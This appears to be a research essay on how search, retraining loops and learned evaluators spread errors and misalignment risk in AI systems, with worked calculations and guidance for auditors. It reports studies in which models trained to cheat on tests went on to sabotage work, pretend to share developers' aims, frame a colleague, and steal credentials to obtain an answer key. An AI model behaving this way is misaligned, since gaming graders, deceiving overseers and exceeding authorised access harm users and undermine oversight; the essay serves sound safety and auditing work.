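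Microsoft's rStar-Math, published in 2025, applies a similar loop to language models. A tree search builds maths solutions step by step and scores each step by how often it leads to the correct answer. The developers train the generator on the highest-scoring correct solutions and the evaluator on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring steps. After four rounds on 747,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model with search solved 90.0% of the MATH benchmark, compared with 58.8% for the original model.

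Repeated rounds of search and retraining can select for high evaluator scores far more strongly than any one search. Suppose a fraction F of the generator's answers score below some level. The winner of best-of-n scores below that level with probability F^n. If the generator learns to reproduce the winners exactly, the next round's winners score below it with probability (F^n)^n, or F^(n²). If the evaluator doesn't change, k rounds therefore have the same effect as one search over n^k answers, so three rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one search over 4,096 answers.

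Real training imitates the winners imperfectly, so the effect is usually smaller. Still, an evaluator that passed a test at a budget of 16 may not be safe in a retraining loop with the same budget.

### Whether errors shrink or grow

How far an error spreads through retraining depends largely on whether something outside the loop rejects the bad answers that the evaluator selects. Suppose 1% of a generator's answers contain a flaw, and the evaluator always ranks flawed answers above sound ones. In each round, the evaluator picks the best of 16 answers, and the generator learns to reproduce the winners that pass a filter. The filter passes every sound winner. The table shows the share of the generator's answers that contain the flaw.

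| Flawed winners that pass the filter | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.86% | 0.74% | 0.63% | 0.44% |

While the flaw is rare, each round multiplies its share by about nq, where n is the search budget and q is the share of flawed winners that pass the filter. The flaw spreads if q is above 1/n and dies out if q is below it, so a larger budget needs a stricter filter. The filter also has to be applied while the flaw is still rare. At a pass rate of 5%, a flaw that starts in 10% of answers grows to 18% after one round.

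Real outcomes can provide such a filter. An answer key removes solutions with wrong final answers, and the result of a game shows who won. But an answer key doesn't filter out padding or bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, so q may be close to 1 for flaws like these.

Labels that the system generates itself offer less protection. If the evaluator's own scores decide which answers count as good, flawed answers that it overrates will pass. A majority vote among the generator's answers can correct occasional mistakes but will confirm a common one. The generator and evaluator can also learn from the same limited data. *CUDA Agent* (2026), for example, uses the same sampled attempts to initialise both before the main stage of training.

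The rStar-Math system improved over four rounds, but its gain combines the effects of a better generator, a better evaluator and search, so it doesn't show whether the evaluator's errors shrank. KataGo's blind spot for circular groups survived years of training on exact game results, probably because the mistake rarely lost games in self-play. Tiwari and colleagues trained language models on PRM scores without any real outcomes, and the models learned to exploit the evaluator. These results suggest that training on real outcomes corrects errors that come up in the loop and can be detected there, while other errors may persist or grow.

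### Wider misbehaviour after learned reward hacking

A generator that learns to exploit its evaluator might also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence for this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a language model ways to cheat on coding tests, through either its instructions or synthetic documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned to cheat, and it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. The summary also lists three measures that reduced the problem: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during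 training that cheating was acceptable (*inoculation prompting*).

Other researchers have reproduced the cheating more reliably than the wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Cheating was common, but misalignment varied widely between models and tests. In the most extreme run that used only synthetic documents, the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three others. For two of the models, the synthetic documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain all of the effect.

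Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models without telling them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no wider misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the synthetic documents in earlier studies may have linked cheating with a malicious character, but accept that their training may have been too weak. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which averaged four or five runs per condition, did find more misalignment after cheating. Inoculation prompting and tasks without loopholes reduced it.

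Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), found severe but more specific misbehaviour in a large model trained on 80 real training environments known to be exploitable. In simulations, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, it never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader to satisfy, so ordinary alignment tests could easily miss the problem. In a separate assessment of real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

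These studies apply only partly to small evaluators. They used reinforcement learning on large language models, and the coding studies used exploitable tests rather than learned scores. A loop that fine-tunes a generator on search winners might have a weaker effect. The closest evidence is a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, which Yudelson and Ivanov also describe. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on example conversations in which an assistant cheats. The cheating carried over to new tasks, but only some of the models became misaligned in other ways.

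### Auditing a system after retraining

Replacing a faulty evaluator fully removes its influence on later choices only if it is done before retraining, because retraining transfers part of that influence to the generator. In the unfiltered example above, 92% of the generator's answers contain the flaw after two rounds. If the developers then install an evaluator that always rejects the flaw, 28% of best-of-16 searches will still return a flawed answer, because all 16 candidates contain it. Before the loop, all 16 candidates would almost never have been flawed.

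The swap test can therefore mislead an auditor. If nearly every candidate has the flaw, changing the evaluator hardly changes the output, and the auditor could conclude that the evaluator matters little. New training data may not help much, because when people compare two answers that both contain the flaw, their choice gives the new evaluator no information about it.

An auditor needs the generator from before the loop began, every later version of the generator and evaluator, and the selected training examples with their scores. Single answers from each version, generated without search, show which habits grew and in which round. To test whether a particular evaluator caused a habit, the developers can repeat a round from the same starting generator with a different evaluator. If the habit no longer appears, they can discard the affected versions, select new training examples with the better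 evaluator, and retrain from the last version that didn't have the habit.

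## Judging whether misalignment risk is concentrated or spread

A generator can keep a habit it learned from an evaluator that developers have since replaced, so the part that caused a problem may not be the part that now contains it. Whether misalignment risk is concentrated in the evaluator therefore depends on which of three questions an overseer is asking:

- Where can a bad preference sit?
- Where can someone detect it?
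- Where can someone correct it?

Sometimes all three questions have the same answer. If a reward model gives extra points for polite endings, the preference sits in the evaluator, controlled edits to its inputs reveal it, and retraining it may remove it. In AlphaEvolve's overlap problem, the three answers differed. The error was in the scoring code, a theorem from outside the system exposed it, and the researchers preferred to fix it by restricting which functions the search could propose.

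For an audit, it makes sense to call risk concentrated in a part if correcting that part alone would remove most of the risk.

### Designs that put the goal in one place

Yann LeCun, at the time Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design that gives an agent's goals their own component. In the planning method that LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes:

1. An *actor* proposes a sequence of actions.
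2. A *world model* predicts the states that would follow.
3. A *cost module* gives each predicted state a number, and the agent adds these up.
4. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total cost, and the agent repeats steps 2 to 4 as needed.
5. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, then plans again.

The actor is the generator here, and the cost module is an evaluator for which low scores are good. The cost of a state s is

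C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are *intrinsic costs*, which engineers build in. For a robot, they might cover overheating, a low battery and pain in nearby humans. The TC terms come from a *critic*, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

LeCun argues that the intrinsic costs define the agent's basic nature, so neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change them. Specifying an objective is also simpler than programming a complete behaviour, and it lets the agent adapt when conditions change.

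This design would give an auditor an obvious place to start, but other parts also affect what the agent prefers. A *configurator* adjusts the weights u and v to suit the task. Suppose a fast plan has a delay cost of 1 and a danger cost of 6, while a slow plan has costs of 5 and 0. With equal weights of 1, the agent prefers the slow plan, because its total cost is 5 and the fast plan's is 7. If the configurator halves the weight on danger, the fast plan's total falls to 4 and the agent prefers it, although the intrinsic costs haven't changed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the open questions.

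*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which restates the design, describes changes in the critic as modelling the influence of culture, norms and other people. Some of the preferences an auditor would most want to check may therefore be in the critic, which keeps learning. Even a perfect cost module also can't penalize a plan for hurting someone if the world model doesn't predict that harm.

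Most large models have no separate cost module. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a way to control their goals anyway, called "retarget the search". It assumes that a capable model contains a search process that can pursue many different goals, and that the model has internal concepts corresponding to the ones people care about. Someone with good enough interpretability tools would find the search process and the concept for the intended goal, then point the search at that concept. People would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth warns that a slightly wrong one could be disastrous in a superintelligent system.

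An evaluator-guided system makes this much easier, because developers can retarget its search by replacing the evaluator. But an objection that Rohin Shah raised in reply to Wentworth's proposal applies here too. Shah argues that no model can compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of what matters is how it came up with those plans. Another commenter points out that if someone changed Stockfish's goal from winning to collecting pawns, its shortcuts for judging who is winning would no longer help.

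Wentworth responds that a general search can work out new shortcuts. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide for any start and finish. That may be true of a very general reasoner, but a generator with fixed weights keeps proposing what its training made likely. If only 0.1% of its answers are short, and developers replace an evaluator that favours long answers with one that favours short ones, a best-of-64 search would find a short answer only about 6% of the time.

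### One evaluator as a single point of failure

Putting the goal in one place also means a mistake there can affect every decision. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steve Byrnes objects that LeCun gives only brief examples of intrinsic costs and doesn't explain how to program them.

Byrnes therefore supplies a possible version. People rate video frames from a robot on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The developers then freeze the network and build it into the intrinsic cost.

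Freezing the network prevents drift, but it also preserves any errors. According to Byrnes, planning could exploit errors in two places:

- **The frozen network** has to score scenes unlike those that people rated. The AI might discover, for example, that a film of happy people gets an extremely good score if it edits the textures in a certain way.
- **The critic** has to predict the intrinsic cost of plans unlike any the AI has tried. A search over unusual plans will tend to find those for which the prediction is much too optimistic.

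Correcting the frozen network wouldn't be enough, because the critic could still be wrong about new plans.

Byrnes admits he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. His most alarming examples involve AI that can invent technology and resist being switched off, so his argument doesn't show that a maths system with a small process reward model is dangerous in that way. But Gao and colleagues measured the same basic problem, since their evaluators were also frozen networks whose errors a larger search found.

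LeCun's more recent version of the design, described in the slides *World Models* (2026), searches for actions that achieve a task objective and has separate *guardrail objectives* for safety. This should help auditors, who could test the guardrails separately. The slides call guardrails both constraints and costs. A hard constraint on danger would rule out the fast plan in the earlier example whatever the weights, while a large enough saving in time could outweigh a cost. A learned guardrail of either kind would also have errors that the search could exploit.

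### How budget, generator and evaluator multiply

The evaluator can only choose from what the generator proposes, and the search budget and selection rule determine how much its errors matter.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, and a harmful candidate outscores all the good ones in its pool 1% of the time. A system that returns one random candidate gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time. A pool of 10,000 contains one harmful candidate on average, so a search that returns the top scorer gives a harmful answer about 1% of the time. At 10,000 questions a day, that is about 100 harmful answers instead of one.

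In general, when the result is small,

chance of a harmful choice ≈ n × r × e,

where n is the search budget, r is the share of candidates that are harmful, and e is the chance that a given harmful candidate outscores all the good ones.

| Search budget (n) | Harmful candidates (r) | Chance that one wins (e) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
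| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A tenfold improvement in the generator reduces the risk as much as a tenfold improvement in the evaluator or a tenfold cut in the budget. On this calculation, the risk is spread across all three, though one may be much easier to improve than the others.

Search reduces harm relative to a single draw only if n × e is below 1. If the evaluator chose at random among 10,000 candidates, a given harmful one would win 0.01% of the time. If e is 1%, the evaluator therefore favours harmful candidates a hundredfold. As n grows, e must fall in proportion, so a larger search requires a better evaluator just to do no worse than a single draw.

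The selection rule can matter as much as the budget. Suppose 1% of harmful candidates contain a phrase that always gets the top score, and the other harmful ones score poorly. If the system picks at random from the 50 highest-scoring candidates instead of taking the top one, the risk at a budget of 10,000 falls from 1% to about 0.02%.

The calculation assumes that e stays the same as the pool grows, which is true for the phrase that always gets the top score. But e will usually fall, because a larger pool contains more good candidates for a harmful one to beat. If harmful and good candidates have the same distribution of scores, e is 1/n, and the risk stays at 0.01% however large the search is.

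Many real evaluators probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the scores of harmful and other candidates are normally distributed with the same mean, but the harmful ones have 1.5 times the standard deviation. As the pool grows from 100 to 10,000, e falls from about 5% to about 0.6%, but the risk still rises from about 5 times that of a single draw to nearly 60 times.

An average r can also hide how unevenly harmful candidates are spread across questions. If they appear on only 1% of questions and make up 1% of the pool there, the overall rate is one in 10,000. If e is 1% for each harmful candidate, independently of the others, a search over 10,000 options would then go wrong on about 63% of those questions and on none of the rest. Overseers should therefore estimate the rates separately for different kinds of question.

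### When a part might pursue its own objective

In these examples, the generator produces harmful candidates by accident. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) considers the possibility that training produces a *mesa-optimizer*, a model that searches for ways to achieve its own objective.

The *base objective* is the standard that training uses to select a model, and the *mesa-objective* is the one the model uses to choose its outputs. *Outer alignment* means that the base objective matches what the programmers want. *Inner alignment* means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective.

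One of their examples is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and both would earn the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate competently to the wrong place.

An evaluator-guided system can fail in the same way even if neither trained part does any optimization. If an evaluator trained on those mazes has learned to give high scores to red things, the search around it will find efficient routes to red objects, even though the evaluator itself does no planning. The system then behaves as if it had the wrong goal. One reason to favour a separate evaluator is that an auditor can compare its scores for a blue door and a red chair.

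For a trained part to have an objective of its own in the stronger sense, it would have to search internally. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce internal search when the model has to handle many different situations. In their toy model, training chooses the x that maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x.

P is the total optimization that training can supply, and N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. x is the amount of optimization the model itself does each time it runs, and f(x) is how much of P is used to give it that ability.

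Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With 2 situations, the best x is 1. With 10, it is 5. With 20 or more, it is 10, and all the training goes into building the internal search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

A small chess evaluator is unlikely to have a hidden objective, because it does one narrow task in a single fast pass and the engine already does the searching. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well, but there is much less pressure to learn it when programmers have written the search themselves. Stockfish's network also has only 17,500 parameters after its first layer, which leaves little room for a second search.

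Unlike a small evaluator, a reward model with 70 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it gives a score has much the same capacity for internal planning as a generator of that size. Calling it an evaluator doesn't make it less risky. A model's size and how it works matter more for judging the risk than its role in the system.

A large generator is a more plausible place for a hidden objective than a small evaluator, because it handles very varied tasks and its written reasoning lets it store intermediate results and plan over many steps. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) was speculative, and said that the conditions for mesa-optimization were poorly understood and that the machine-learning systems of the time certainly didn't produce dangerous examples. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which attacked outside systems in simulations to obtain an answer key, has since made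 the concern more concrete. It shows that a large model can learn to pursue high grades in ways its developers didn't want, but not that it does so through an internal search with a fixed objective.

Such a generator would make the product calculation too optimistic, because it would no longer produce harmful candidates by accident. It might produce them mainly where the evaluator is weak, which would raise e well above the rate for typical harmful answers. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023), a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model, such as an evaluator, if the helper supplies its training signal or if the main system has *situational awareness*, meaning that it knows facts about its own circumstances. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal hardly depends on the helper's output. The risk also depends on the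 main system's abilities, including how much computation it can spend on finding an exploit.

### Four configurations and where to audit them

The table applies the 10,000-candidate example to four common arrangements. Its figures depend on the stated assumptions, so they are more useful for comparing the arrangements than for predicting failure rates.

| Configuration | Harmful choices | Where to start the audit |
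|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator, learned evaluator | 1% | The evaluator's scores for harmful candidates |
| The same, with an exact final check | 0% if the check catches every harmful candidate, 0.1% if it misses a tenth of them | What the check leaves out |
| Generator and evaluator built on the same base model | About 9% if the shared base triples both r and e | Preferences that the two parts share |
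| Retraining loop | Almost 100% after one unfiltered round, if the winning flaw always gets the top score | The generator's answers without search |

**Frozen generator with a learned evaluator.** If the generator never trained on the evaluator's scores, it has had no opportunity to learn that evaluator's errors, so most of the effort should go into finding harmful candidates that score well. The full-budget test requires a lot of grading when failures are very rare. To show that fewer than one search in 100,000 returns something harmful, the reference judge would have to grade about 300,000 winners and find none harmful.

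Measuring the factors separately can take much less work. Suppose the budget is 100 candidates and the judge finds nothing harmful in 30,000 random candidates, so r, the rate of harmful candidates, is probably below 0.01%. The overseer then plants one known harmful answer in each of 3,000 ordinary pools and none of them wins, so e, the chance that a harmful answer wins, is probably below 0.1%. Multiplying the two limits by the budget gives a risk of at most one in 100,000, with about 90% confidence. This works only if the planted answers resemble the harmful ones that the generator actually writes, and if r and e don't vary together across kinds of question.

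The audit should shift towards the generator if single draws are already harmful too often, if swapping in a better evaluator barely changes the failure rate, or if there are signs that the generator takes the evaluator into account. To check for the third, an overseer could run the same questions with and without a description of the scoring system in the prompt. If the description makes harmful candidates more common or more likely to win, a frozen generator is less reassuring than it seems.

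**An exact final check.** *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses programs and mathematical proofs as outputs that a system can run or check. When such a check is in place, auditors should look for harmful options that would pass it. For example, a program might pass every test and still delete a user's files, or a valid proof might prove a slightly different statement from the one people wanted.

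The search can exploit these gaps, as it did with the CUDA kernels, just as it can exploit a learned evaluator. People should review accepted options for properties that the check doesn't cover. If they find one that nobody can add to the check, the evaluator and generator need as much attention as they would without the check. The same applies if candidates can do damage before the final check. An agent that sends emails or changes a database while exploring its options may cause harm before the check rejects its final answer.

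Experiments by Christian and colleagues with Llama and Gemma showed that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. If the generator is built on the same base model as the evaluator, it may produce more answers with an unwanted tendency, and the evaluator may also score those answers higher. In the example, tripling both r (to 0.03%) and e (to 3%) raises the risk about ninefold. This joint effect is an inference, because the experiments did not test the reward models in a search with a generator from the same family.

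An overseer can test for it by taking a generator and an evaluator from each of two families and testing all four pairings. Training each pair on the same data makes the results easier to interpret. If outputs with the unwanted tendency are selected unusually often only when both parts come from one family, the shared base is probably responsible. If this happens with one evaluator regardless of the generator, the overseer can treat the system like the first configuration. If it happens in all four pairings, the cause may be something they all share, such as the preference data.

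The reference judge should be a person or a model from outside both families. Changing only the evaluator's base may reduce e without changing r, so fixing the problem might require work on both parts even if they inherited it from one source.

Retraining the generator on the winners of a search can make a rare harmful answer much more frequent. Suppose again that 1% of harmful candidates contain a phrase that always gets the top score. Candidates with the phrase make up one in a million of the generator's answers, and about 1% of the winners when the search budget is 10,000. If the generator learns to reproduce the winners exactly, the phrase appears in 1% of its answers after one round. The next pool of 10,000 will almost certainly include it, so an audit should start with the generator. After that first round, 300 single draws have a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once, whereas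 before it they would almost certainly have included none.

Even LeCun's design, with its explicit costs, contains a loop of this kind. Planning takes a lot of computation, so LeCun proposes training a policy to imitate the actions that planning selects. The policy can then act immediately, without consulting the cost module, or supply a starting point for further planning. If engineers later correct an intrinsic cost, the policy will keep following the old preference until they retrain it. In his 2026 slides, LeCun recommends planning over reinforcement learning, and using reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't have the predicted outcome. This would leave fewer preferences in the policy, but the critic could still change after an audit.

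Effort can move back to the evaluator if the harmful share of single draws stays flat over several rounds and a filter based on real outcomes keeps rejecting the flawed winners. The overseer can also run the current evaluator with the original generator and then with the latest one, at the same budget. If the two systems fail equally often, the loop has probably added little, and correcting the evaluator may be enough. If the system with the latest generator fails much more often, the developers will have to correct the generator as well.
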